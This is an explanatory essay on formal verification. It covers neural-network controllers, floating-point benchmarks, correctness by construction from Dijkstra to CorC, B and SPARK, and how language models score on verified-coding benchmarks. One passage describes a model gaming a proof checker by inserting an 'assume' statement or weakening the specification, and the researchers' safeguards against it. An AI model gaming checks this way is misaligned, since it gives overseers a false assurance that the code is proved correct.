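The first term is less than 1.25 in size, and the other three are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum is therefore less than 3, so the car stays within 3 metres of the centre and on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the precondition holds again and the argument repeats for ever. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. It would work equally well for the formula c = s₀ − 2s₁, which makes the expression in brackets zero. We can specify this controller because we already know that this formula is a good one, and the contract in effect requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of it.

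The network doesn't receive metres, however. The program first rescales readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The user states the contract in metres, and Vehicle translates it into two queries for the network verifier Marabou. With x₁ and x₀ for the rescaled readings and y for the output, they ask whether any x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 give

16x₁ − 8x₀ + y ≤ 2.75 or 16x₁ − 8x₀ + y ≥ 5.25

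If neither has a solution, the network satisfies the contract. A reader could not tell from these numbers that they concern a road. Without such a translation, developers typically write the property three times (for training, for the network verifier and for the proof assistant) and have to trust that all three versions mean the same thing.

The translation isn't always exact. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "no" or "yes" input, which the program encodes as 0 or 1. Requiring x = 0 or x = 1 splits the problem into two cases, and ten such inputs would produce 1,024. Most users therefore allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over that range is still valid, but a counterexample may rely on a value such as 0.97, which is neither "no" nor "yes".

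With a camera, the embedding gap raises the same problem as defining a pedestrian. The encoding would have to describe how any possible street, in any weather, turns into pixels. The car's sensor reading can be described as a distance plus an error of at most 0.25, but nobody has a comparable description for a camera image of a street.

### Following a controlled system over time

A controller acts on a physical system, and the result becomes the controller's next input. A proof about the network alone doesn't show that this closed loop is safe, because a series of individually reasonable commands can still lead to a crash. The car proof covered all future steps at once, but somebody had to find the right contract. That proof's model moves in discrete steps, though Daggitt and colleagues note that a continuous one would also have been possible, for example in the prover KeYmaera X. *Verification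 of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses that prover for a car with a neural controller.

If nobody knows a suitable invariant, a tool can instead compute which states the system can reach:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose every command that the network can give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that can follow, including those between two commands.
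4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, and repeat with the new set.

Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the network computes the command u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The state then halves at every step. But if the tool records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the real state is within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range extends to about 58 on either side.

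Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. If a tool records that u equals −x/2 with an error of at most 0.05, the computed range shrinks towards the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. This works because the system dampens errors. If it multiplied every deviation by 1.1, an error of 0.05 in each step would add up to about 58 after 50 steps. The tool could divide the initial set into smaller pieces, but with six state variables and ten pieces for each, it would have to follow a million boxes. Unless the computed set eventually falls inside a set that the tool has already covered, the proof covers only the steps computed so far.

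Tools of this kind are compared every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for systems with neural controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, applied five tools to 12 benchmarks and found results comparable to the year before, with slightly shorter computing times for two of the tools on some benchmarks. A newcomer, immrax, abstracted the problems differently from the other four tools, and its results differed from theirs on two benchmarks, a pendulum and an attitude control problem. So even with the same network, the outcome can depend on how a tool represents the problem. The 2026 edition had four tools and again 12 benchmarks, according to the workshop's collection of abstracts, *ARCH26*.

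### Ordinary software verifiers on network code

A deployed network is software, so we might be able to verify it with existing tools for C programs. These tools have the advantage of modeling the rounded arithmetic that the computer uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this matters with SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result, but in 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375 and 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

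NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For most of the programs, the right answer was established independently, either by trying every possible 32-bit input or by constructing the program so that the answer follows. For the two groups of networks taken from the neural network competition, the verdicts that a property holds come from verifiers that use real numbers. The counterexamples were checked by running them on the C code, and those for 2 of 208 properties no longer worked.

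Eight software verifiers each had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average they gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest.

| What the program contains | Programs | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single layer, with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| An activation function | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| A mathematical function | 58 | 16% | 14% |
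| A network built for the benchmark | 380 | 6% to 10% | 0% to 4% |
| A control network from the competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| A probability network from the competition | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Individual tools' results differed widely from the averages. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues are among ESBMC's developers, but they ran the unmodified version from the 2024 software verification competition.

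ESBMC's proofs were also mostly limited to small networks. In one group of networks, with layers of 4 to 24 neurons, it proved properties only for those with layers of 4 neurons, which have fewer than 80 parameters by Manino and colleagues' formula. For the larger networks it found only counterexamples. In another group, built from logical formulas, it settled every query for networks with up to about 320 parameters, but few for larger ones. The best network verifiers can handle the much larger ACAS Xu networks, but their proofs are for exact real numbers instead of the computer's rounded ones.

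Mathematical functions cause some of the trouble, since a verifier may not have the C library's code for computing an exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, but ESBMC solved fewer programs because it had more code to analyse.

The benchmark has already improved the tools. An earlier version led ESBMC's developers to discover a serious bug. On the new benchmark, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none in the 2024 release. The 2025 release solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 release gave none but solved only 114. Manino and colleagues now want to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds, which work for network verifiers, to rounded arithmetic.

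## How is a program written so that it is correct by construction?

The seL4 developers finished their proof on time partly because they were free to rearrange the code. Correctness by construction gives developers the most freedom of this kind, because they start with only the specification. Before adding each piece of code, they work out what it must achieve for the proof to succeed.

### Dijkstra's argument

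By the late 1960s, a few researchers were proving that existing programs met their specifications. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Dijkstra proposed deriving the program from its specification instead, since someone has to write the program anyway.

In his example, two processes share a buffer. A producer puts portions of data into it and a consumer takes them out, and the consumer must never take anything from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of portions in the buffer, so the requirement became n ≥ 0. He then examined each step that changes n:

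- Adding a portion sets n to n + 1. If n ≥ 0, then n + 1 ≥ 0, so this step is always safe.
- Removing a portion sets n to n − 1, which keeps n ≥ 0 only if n was at least 1. The consumer must therefore wait while n = 0.

Dijkstra worked out which process had to wait, and when, before he wrote any code to make it wait. For a simple buffer, it is obvious which process must wait and when, but he pointed out that the same analysis finds the dangerous steps when the rules are more complicated.

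Constructing the program this way also meant that Dijkstra didn't have to check whether any other line changes n, because he had introduced n himself and changed it only in the steps that use the buffer. Someone who verifies the finished program has to read all of it to make sure.

Dijkstra (1970) claimed in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that a programmer who develops the proof alongside the program produces both with less effort than the program alone would have taken. He later explained that the programmer uses the planned proof as a guide to writing the program. He also wanted programmers to state an invariant for every loop they write and prove that the loop terminates, which rules out many tangled programs from the start.

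In 1968 he stressed that derivation still takes mathematical invention, and he admitted that the last step of his own example seemed to some early readers to come out of a magician's box.

### The refinement rules

*LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering* (Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues) attributes the modern form of the method to Derrick Kourie and Bruce Watson, who built on the work of Dijkstra, Carroll Morgan and Ralph-Johan Back. David Gries taught Dijkstra's style in an influential textbook. Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* (1990) treats specifications as programs that a computer cannot run yet. Back and Joakim von Wright develop the underlying theory in *Refinement Calculus*.

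A development starts from a Hoare triple {P} S {Q} in which S stands for code that nobody has written yet. Each rule replaces S with a programming construct, which may contain further unwritten parts, and imposes a side condition that the developer has to prove:

| Construct | What the developer chooses | Side condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, x := E | The expression E | P implies Q with E in place of x |
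| Sequence, S₁ then S₂ | An intermediate condition M | S₁ leads from P to M, and S₂ from M to Q |
| Choice, if G then S₁ else S₂ | The test G | S₁ leads from "P and G" to Q, and S₂ from "P and not G" to Q |
| Loop, while G do S₁ | The test G, an invariant I and a quantity V | P implies I; "I and not G" implies Q; S₁ preserves I whenever G holds, and lowers V without taking it below 0 |

These are the rules for checking a finished program, used here to derive a program from its specification. Two more rules let the developer replace Q with a stronger postcondition, or P with a weaker precondition, at any point. Because every rule preserves correctness, the finished program meets the original specification if all side conditions hold.

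*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced a more general form of choice in which several tests may hold at once. To set z to the larger of x and y, a program can have the branch z := x for x ≥ y and the branch z := y for y ≥ x. If x and y are equal, either branch gives the right answer, so the programmer needn't choose between them. The side condition is then that at least one test always holds.

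### Deriving an integer square root

For a whole number n ≥ 0, the integer square root is the largest whole number a whose square is at most n. The postcondition is

a² ≤ n < (a + 1)²

For n = 10, this gives a = 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The specification must also list the variables the program may change. Otherwise the assignments n := 0 and a := 0 would satisfy it, since 0 ≤ 0 < 1. The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* therefore include this list in every specification. Here the program may change a and any new variables, but not n.

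No single assignment achieves the postcondition using ordinary arithmetic, so we need a loop, and a loop needs an invariant. The postcondition makes two demands on a at once, which are hard to meet together but easy to meet separately. We therefore replace a + 1 with a new variable b, and the goal becomes

a² ≤ n < b² and b = a + 1

This implies the original postcondition. We keep the first part, a² ≤ n < b², as the invariant and run the loop until the second part, b = a + 1, holds. The loop's test is therefore b ≠ a + 1.

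The invariant must hold before the loop starts. By the assignment rule, a := 0 requires 0² ≤ n, which the precondition guarantees. For b we need a number whose square exceeds n, and n + 1 works because (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 > n. The simpler choice b := n would fail for n = 0 and n = 1, although a test with n = 10 would not reveal the mistake.

The loop must bring a and b closer together, so we require the gap b − a to fall on every pass. Suppose we pick some m strictly between a and b. Setting either a or b to m narrows the gap, but the assignment rule allows us to set a to m only if m² ≤ n, and b to m only if n < m². Exactly one of these conditions always holds, so we use them to choose between the two assignments.

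It remains to find m. Both variables are whole numbers of at least 0, so the invariant implies a < b. Since b is not a + 1, it is at least a + 2, and the midpoint, rounded down, lies strictly between them. The program is complete:

```
a := 0
b := n + 1
while b ≠ a + 1 do
    m := (a + b) div 2
    if m² ≤ n then a := m
    else b := m
```

For n = 10, it runs as follows:

| Pass | a | b | m | Comparison | Change |
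|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 25 > 10 | b becomes 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 ≤ 10 | a becomes 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 ≤ 10 | a becomes 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 16 > 10 | b becomes 4 |

Now b = a + 1, so the loop stops with a = 3.

### What the proof determines and what it leaves open

Once we have chosen the invariant, the proof determines some lines of the program almost completely and others only loosely:

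| Line | What the proof requires | What the programmer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| a := 0 | a² ≤ n | Any such a, though 0 is the only constant that works for every n |
| b := n + 1 | n < b² | Any number that is large enough |
| while b ≠ a + 1 | The loop stops only when b = a + 1 | Only an equivalent test, such as b > a + 1 |
| m := (a + b) div 2 | a < m < b | Any whole number in between |
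| if m² ≤ n … | Each branch preserves the invariant | Nothing that changes the result |

The choice of m greatly affects speed. For n = 1,000,000, the program finds the answer in about 20 passes if m is the midpoint. With m := a + 1 it needs 1,001 passes, and with m := b − 1 it needs 999,001. All three versions are correct because the specification has no requirement on speed.

The programmer also chose the invariant. We could instead have kept only a² ≤ n as the invariant and looped while (a + 1)² ≤ n, adding 1 to a on each pass. This program is shorter and easier to prove correct, but it takes 1,000 passes for the same n.

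No rule determines which invariant will lead to a good program, but one useful habit is to replace part of the postcondition with a variable. Morgan does this to derive insertion sort, a simple method for sorting a list. The first 0 elements are in order at the start, and the first N must be in order at the end, so he introduces a variable k that goes from 0 to N. The inner loop moves one new element into place. His first invariant for it fails because it requires the old elements to stay sorted, which no gradual movement of the new element can preserve. He has to weaken it to require that all elements *but one* are in order. Morgan points out about an earlier decision in the same derivation that the developer risks ending up with no code, but not with wrong code.

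### Several methods under one name

Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge say that the B method, SPARK and an older method called VDM are based on correctness by construction. People also use the term for programs that a computer generates. What guarantees correctness differs from one use to the next:

| Approach | What people write | What guarantees correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise refinement, as in CorC | A specification, then one refinement at a time | Sound rules, and a prover that checks each side condition |
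| B method | A series of increasingly concrete models | Proofs for every model and refinement, plus a trusted translator |
| Praxis process with SPARK | A formal specification, a design and code | Proofs of selected properties, with reviews and tests for the rest |
| Automatic synthesis | A specification, often with a list of permitted constructs | A solver that checks the program it finds |
| Certified code generator | Parameters for a generator | One theorem that covers all the code it generates |

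### CorC and the comparison with post-hoc proof

CorC is an editor for developing programs with the refinement rules, in a simple language with Java expressions. It shows each program's development as a tree, with the specification at the root and assignments at the ends of the branches. The verifier KeY checks the rules' side conditions. If KeY cannot prove an assignment correct, the developer only needs to check that assignment and the conditions on the path back to the root.

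KeY can also verify finished Java programs, so CorC's developers used it to compare the two approaches on eight textbook algorithms with identical specifications. KeY proved seven of them with both approaches, and took less time for the versions developed in CorC. The largest difference was for a pattern-matching algorithm, which took nearly a minute in CorC and more than 24 minutes as a finished program. These are computing times and don't measure the programmer's effort. KeY could not prove binary search automatically with either approach, because it has difficulty with the division that halves the range. The square root program contains the same kind of division.

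Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, studied the programmers instead. Ten students from a software quality course each solved one task in CorC and another by writing Java code and verifying it with KeY. One task was to find the largest element of a list. The other, much like the division program verified earlier, was to divide with remainder without using the built-in operations. The students received the precondition and postcondition, and had 30 minutes per task.

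| Result, out of ten programs | CorC | Java and KeY |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 4 | 8 |
| Small error | 3 | 1 |
| Major errors | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 2 | 0 |
| Verified | 3 | 2 |

More of the programs that students wrote in plain Java were correct, but the students verified only a quarter of those. Runge and colleagues examined 347 saved versions and found that verification usually failed because of the invariant. No student verified a program with KeY on the first attempt, even when the code was correct. Some then rewrote correct code instead of fixing the invariant, and one correct program was changed as many as ten times, remaining correct but unproven.

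With CorC, the students changed their code less, and most said that it was better for avoiding or fixing errors. However, they knew Java's syntax much better than CorC's, and the two incomplete programs probably reflect trouble with the editor. With ten participants, the difference between three and two verified programs means nothing, and even the difference between eight and four correct ones could be chance. The study doesn't support Dijkstra's claim that construction takes less effort than ordinary programming, at least for beginners, but it doesn't refute the claim for people who have practised the method for years.

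### The B method and the Paris Metro

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method, which applies refinement to whole systems. A developer first describes a system as an abstract machine, which has variables, operations and an invariant that every operation must preserve. For example, a model of a train might have the invariant that the doors are closed or the speed is 0. The operation that opens the doors then needs the precondition that the speed is 0, because otherwise the prover cannot show that the operation preserves the invariant.

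The developer then replaces the machine with increasingly concrete models. An abstract model might record the occupied sections of a track as a set, and the next model as an array of true and false values. The developer has to prove that each operation on the array matches one on the set, just as the seL4 proof matched a queue with a set of threads. The last model uses only simple constructs, which a tool translates into a language such as Ada or C.

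The best-known application is Line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Matra Transport used B for the safety-critical software that controls the trains. Its developers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. The development required about 27,800 proofs, and people had to help the prover with fewer than one in ten. Matra reported no bugs after the proofs, in testing or in operation, and in 2007 the line was still using the first version of the software.

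This is impressive for a system about ten times as large as seL4. But the report comes from the people who built the software, and nobody built a version of the Line 14 software without B for comparison. Railway signalling also suits the method unusually well, because its safety rules are precise and change slowly, and an accident would cost far more than the proofs.

### Praxis and SPARK

The British company Praxis, later part of Altran, called its engineering process "correctness by construction". Its engineers tried to make mistakes hard to introduce and to find any that remained as early as possible. They wrote specifications in formal notation, checked each stage of a project against the one before, and wrote the critical code in SPARK. SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out constructs whose meaning is unclear or hard to analyse and adds contracts that tools can check.

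Engineers who follow this process might prove that SPARK code never divides by zero or reads outside an array, and that it has a few important security properties. They rely on reviews and tests for the rest, so the process doesn't produce one theorem that relates the finished program to its full specification.

Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman of Praxis described a system of about 100,000 lines of code that issues certificates for smart cards. Its users found four defects in the first year, or 0.04 per thousand lines. The engineers wrote only about 30% of it in SPARK and the less critical parts in other languages, including C++. SHOLIS, an earlier Praxis system that advises ships' crews on helicopter landings, had 0.22 defects per thousand lines.

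These rates count only the defects that somebody noticed, so they depend on how many people use a system and how they use it. They also don't separate the effect of the process from that of having very capable engineers, since Praxis chose both the projects and the people.

The US National Security Agency tested how much work the process takes by commissioning Tokeneer, an access-control system for a secure room. Praxis delivered about 10,000 lines of SPARK in 260 person-days, or slightly more than a person-year. The seL4 team expected a kernel of 8,700 lines to take eight person-years, even with its existing tools. A kernel is harder to write than an access-control system, but much of the difference comes from Tokeneer's weaker guarantee, since its proofs covered only selected properties.

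### Programs from a solver

In automatic synthesis, a computer searches for a program that meets the specification. Kodetzki and colleagues distinguish several approaches. Deductive synthesis extracts a program from a proof that the specification can be met. Inductive synthesis generalises from example inputs and outputs, so the program isn't guaranteed to be correct on other inputs unless it is checked separately.

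Counterexample-guided synthesis combines a search with a verifier. Suppose we want a program that sets r to the absolute value of i, and allow it to use only i, −i and the test i < 0:

1. The search proposes r := i. The verifier rejects it with the counterexample i = −1.
2. The search looks for a program that is right for −1 and proposes r := −i. The verifier rejects it with i = 1.
3. The search looks for a program that is right for both and proposes "if i < 0 then r := −i else r := i". The verifier proves it correct for every i.

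Each counterexample eliminates many candidate programs, but the number of possible programs still grows exponentially with program length. With 10 options for each of 12 places in a program, there are a trillion candidates.

Kodetzki and colleagues tested a synthesis tool based on the solver cvc5 on 57 tasks from existing CorC developments. It solved six of them, all from two simple algorithms. The tool supports only basic assignments, so it could not attempt any task that required changing a list or calling a function. Language models did much better on the same tasks. Each task covered only a small part of a program whose structure and invariants a person had already chosen, so synthesising a complete program from its postcondition alone would be considerably harder.

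Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. A reactive system, such as a lift controller, keeps responding to its surroundings and never finishes. Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for stating what must always or eventually happen in such a system. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from specifications in this logic can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Practical tools therefore restrict the specifications they accept or handle only small components.

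### Fiat Cryptography

A certified code generator produces only one kind of program, so it doesn't need an open-ended search. Researchers at MIT developed Fiat Cryptography in the proof assistant Rocq to generate the arithmetic code for elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers use to set up secure connections. This code calculates with whole numbers of several hundred bits and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Experts used to write it by hand for each prime and type of processor, because general-purpose code was too slow.

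Many of these primes are slightly less than a power of two, which makes remainders easier to compute. The same trick works in decimal with the prime 97, which is 100 − 3. Since 100 leaves the remainder 3, we can replace every 100 with 3:

4,321 = 43 × 100 + 21 → 43 × 3 + 21 = 150 → 1 × 3 + 50 = 53

Dividing 4,321 by 97 does leave 53. The same reasoning works for any modulus of the form s − c, because s then leaves the same remainder as c. Fiat Cryptography contains general algorithms of this kind that have been proved correct once. To obtain code for a widely used prime, a user supplies s = 2²⁵⁵ and c = 19, and the generator carries out every calculation that depends only on these numbers, leaving a list of simple operations without loops. Another proof shows that this transformation preserves the result, so the correctness theorem covers the generated code.

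The developers generated code for 80 primes and reported that it was about as fast as the best handwritten C code. Google included some of it in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library used by Chrome and Android. As with CompCert, users benefit from the proof without writing any proofs themselves. But a new kind of algorithm requires a new proof from experts, and the guarantee covers the generated C code but not its translation by an ordinary compiler.

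### Does construction save effort?

In 1972, Dijkstra thought that before the end of the decade, programmers might be able to build the most demanding systems of the day with a few percent of the labour they then required, and virtually without bugs. This didn't happen, but few programmers adopted the method, so the failed prediction is weak evidence of how well it works. His argument also depended on good abstractions keeping the effort proportional to a program's length. Heiser cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which suggests that this is hard to achieve in practice.

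Construction requires more writing before the code is finished. The Line 14 developers wrote more lines of B than the tools generated in Ada. In the comparison of eight algorithms, the Java versions with their specifications were 8% to 29% shorter than the CorC versions, which need conditions between the steps. The developer also has to find the same invariants as in a post-hoc proof. But construction can save the developer from having to find out why a proof of finished code failed, and from restructuring code that is hard to prove. Whether this outweighs the extra writing probably depends on how often the first version would have been wrong.

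Writing the original specification takes the same amount of work with either approach. Runge and colleagues gave their students the specifications, so their study doesn't measure that work.

Correctness by construction doesn't directly help with existing code. A company could rewrite an old component from a specification, but it would first have to find out what the component does, including behaviour that customers rely on. The company can more easily construct a new component and write contracts for the old code that the component calls. The proof of the new component then depends on the old code meeting those contracts, which somebody has to verify or test separately.

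Critics also argue that real requirements are never complete enough to derive a program from. Dijkstra replied that they confuse "exact" with "complete". Developers usually know some broad requirements exactly, and can prove that the top levels of a program meet them while leaving the details open. This is a good answer for changes that affect only the details. For example, if users of the square root program later want the *nearest* whole number, we keep the program and add one line after it that increases a by 1 if n > a² + a. The old postcondition becomes the precondition of the new line, and the existing proof still holds.

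Other changes invalidate the existing proof. Suppose the program has to run with 32-bit integers. For n = 92,681, the first midpoint is 46,341, and its square exceeds the largest 32-bit integer. In Java the result wraps around to a negative number, which is less than n, so the program sets a to 46,341. The correct answer is 304. We now have to prove that the result of every operation fits in 32 bits, and we can't do so for m². The repair is easy here, because b only has to start at a number whose square exceeds n. If we start with b := 46341, that holds for every 32-bit n, and m² always fits. In a large system, a new requirement like this can affect hundreds of invariants, which have to be proved again even if the program was constructed step by step.

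## Can language models write programs together with their proofs?

Language models have become good at finding the invariants that a proof needs, at least for small programs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as using a language model to generate code with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. The model's guesses don't have to be reliable, because a separate program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong. By late 2026, models had also written proofs for parts of the software behind the messaging app Signal, although people had written that code years earlier.

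### Four ways to combine a model with a checker

| Workflow | What is fixed at the start | What the model may change when a proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prove finished code | Specification and code | The proof |
| Generate, check and repair | Specification | Code and proof, often in a whole new version |
| Develop code and proof together | Specification | The line or invariant that a failed obligation points to |
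| Fill in refinement steps | Specification, program structure and invariants | One assignment or function call |

To see how generating, checking and repairing works, suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 0 to n:

- precondition: n ≥ 0
- postcondition: 2s = n(n + 1)

The model receives a file that contains this specification and a gap for the program. It might fill the gap like this:

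```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    invariant 2·s = i·(i + 1)
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The checker derives the usual three obligations for a loop. At the start, both sides of the invariant are 0. After one more pass, 2s is i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2), so the invariant holds for the new i. But on exit, the checker can use only 2s = i(i + 1) and i ≥ n, which don't imply the postcondition. For example, n = 2, i = 3 and s = 6 satisfy both, although 2s is 12 and n(n + 1) is 6. The checker therefore reports that the postcondition might not hold.

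The program never reaches that state, because i rises by 1 at a time and the loop stops at n. The code is correct, but the proof is missing a fact. The model receives the error message and adds a second invariant, i ≤ n. This holds at the start because n ≥ 0, and each pass preserves it because the loop runs only while i < n. On exit, i ≤ n and i ≥ n give i = n, so the postcondition follows and the checker accepts the program.

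The students who used KeY got stuck at the same point, and some of them rewrote correct code. A model might do that too, or it might cheat by adding "assume i = n" after the loop, which tells the checker to accept the missing fact without proof. Bursuc and colleagues therefore search each answer for such statements and prevent the model from editing the specification. On most tasks, their models had five attempts.

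Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, built a system for developing code and proof together, and named it after Dijkstra, whose middle name was Wybe. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a program with invariants in Velvet, a language for programs with loops and changing variables that runs inside the proof assistant Lean.
2. Velvet derives the proof obligations, and the solver cvc5 proves the routine ones.
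3. Several copies of the model work in parallel, each trying to prove one of the remaining obligations in Lean.
4. If a copy concludes that its obligation is unprovable, it requests a change to the program.
5. The model revises the program, and the system tries to reuse the proofs that it already has.

In the example, the copy working on the exit obligation would find no upper limit on i, so the revision would add i ≤ n to the invariant. The revision could reuse the proof that each pass preserves 2s = i(i + 1). If the invariant had instead included i < n, which is false after the last pass, the request would be for a weaker one.

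A model has much less freedom when it fills in refinement steps. Kodetzki and colleagues asked models only for the assignments and method calls that a developer still has to write after choosing the refinement rules. The model may not add loops, branches or new variables, and KeY checks the result. For instance, in a search for the largest element of a list A, one step starts with A[i] as the largest of the first j elements and with A[j] greater than A[i]. The step must make A[i] the largest of the first j + 1 elements, so the right answer is i := j.

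Each of the four models attempted each of the 57 tasks ten times, with no chance to repair a failed answer. KeY verified 79% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.7, 72% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69% from Grok 4.3 and 67% from GPT-5.5. The headline figure of 80.7% for Claude includes ten more answers that the researchers judged correct but KeY could not prove.

Asking again would not have helped much. Claude got the same result in all ten runs on 45 of the 57 tasks, and it failed every time on eight of those. Across the four models, 41% of failures were empty answers and 14% were correct code that KeY couldn't verify.

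Types can restrict a model in a similar way. In Lean, a programmer can declare that a function takes an integer i and returns a number r together with a proof that r ≥ 0 and that r equals i or −i. Lean then rejects any version of the function that doesn't supply the proof.

### Which of these is correct by construction?

If "correct by construction" means that every step of development preserves correctness, only the refinement workflow clearly qualifies, and only because KeY rejects wrong steps. About a fifth of Claude's answers failed that check, so the model itself doesn't guarantee correctness. WybeCoder develops the proof and program together, as Dijkstra advised, but its intermediate programs may be wrong, and only the last version has a complete proof. Generating, checking and repairing programs in this way resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, with a language model proposing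 the programs. Proving finished code is post-hoc verification, whether a person or a model writes the proof.

Once a checker accepts the result, these differences don't affect the guarantee, because the checker examines only the final program, its specification and its proof. A proof that a model found after 500 attempts gives the same guarantee as one written by Dijkstra.

The workflow might still affect how often a model succeeds, but there is little evidence that it does. Gloeckle and colleagues compared WybeCoder's division of labour with a single agent that reads the error messages and revises its file. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the tasks as a single agent and 66.7% with the divided version, even though the divided version could make twice as many model calls. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro, did better with the divided version. On harder sorting algorithms,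 the divided version kept making progress over hundreds of calls, but this comes from a few examples. None of these studies compares all four workflows on the same tasks.

The workflow also determines how much damage a model can do. A model that edits a whole project needs closer supervision than one that writes a single assignment statement and cannot change the specification, because it can weaken the specification or break another module.

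### Benchmark results since 2025

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, including some with known defects that could serve as repair exercises. In the main comparison, Bursuc's team tested nine models on 2,200 to 2,400 tasks in each of three languages. Two of the three are Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Both rely on an SMT solver for most of the proof.

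| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The paper's summary reports the higher figures, which combine the successes of all nine models. Combining them would be misleading for ordinary code, because a user wouldn't know which of the nine answers was right. With a checker, anyone willing to pay for nine models can find the correct answer automatically.

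Rust is harder than Dafny partly because proofs in Verus must rule out overflow in machine integers, while Dafny uses mathematical integers. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do worse in Lean because their Lean training was mainly in mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof can also see at all times what remains to be proved, while the models received this information only five times.

The success rates also overstate how many useful programs the models wrote. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original task. Roughly a quarter of the verified programs may therefore solve a different problem from the intended one.

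Models were already better at proving finished code correct. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. The paper's summary puts the later figure at 96%, but that again combines several models.

Results on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, depend heavily on the set-up. In the September 2025 experiments, the best single model solved 15% of the tasks. In December 2025, the company Harmonic reported 96.8% for its agent Aristotle. Gloeckle and colleagues reported their 74.1% in March 2026, on versions of the same tasks that require loops and changing variables. They also cite a proof success rate of only 10% for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test that allowed 16 attempts at repair. Their own agent could make up to 512 model calls per task and used cvc5 to prove the routine obligations.

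Verina's scores also need careful interpretation because some of its specifications are impossible to satisfy. Gloeckle's team let the model prove that a specification was impossible instead of writing a program, and counted that proof as a success. The models found 12 impossible specifications, so the 74.1% score corresponds to about 128 verified programs, or 68% of the tasks. At most 177 of the 189 original tasks (94%) can have a solution, so a score of 96.8% or 100% must include disproofs or depend on corrected specifications.

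In May 2026, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, published a harder test. It contains 1,006 problems from the programming competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus. The strongest of ten models, GPT-5.5, did very differently on each part of the job:

| What the model had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, from a description in English | 97.5% |
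| Formal specification | 57.2% |
| Proof | 13.8% |
| All three | 6.8% |

If success on the three parts were independent, the overall success rate would be the product of the first three rates, 7.7%, which is close to the actual result. Most of the loss comes from the proofs. The reference proofs have up to 1,769 lines and up to 157 loop invariants.

However, the way Xie and colleagues built the benchmark suggests that models can do considerably better with help. They gave a library of lemmas and example proofs to a coding agent that used an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and let it repair its proofs repeatedly. If it had not succeeded after 20 minutes, an expert gave it advice or finished the proof. They discarded problems that remained unverified after another 20 minutes, so every problem in the benchmark has a proof that the agent and an expert could find within 40 minutes.

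### Answers that the model may have copied

Sometimes the specification already contains the answer. In one Verina task, the program has to count the numbers in a list that are below a threshold. The postcondition requires the result to equal the value of a formula that Lean can run. The model can copy this formula into the program, and the proof then only has to show that the formula equals itself.

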